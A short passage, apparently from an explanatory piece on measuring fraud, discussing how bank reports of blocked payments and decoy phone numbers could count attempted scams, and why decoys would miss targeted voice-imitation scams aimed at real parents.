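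Banks could similarly report the suspicious payments they block, which would put some failed frauds on record. Researchers can also count attempted scams by setting up decoy phone numbers and recording who calls. Decoys work for mass calls about taxes and prizes, but they would miss a scammer who imitates a daughter's voice to ask for £3,000, because that scam targets real parents.
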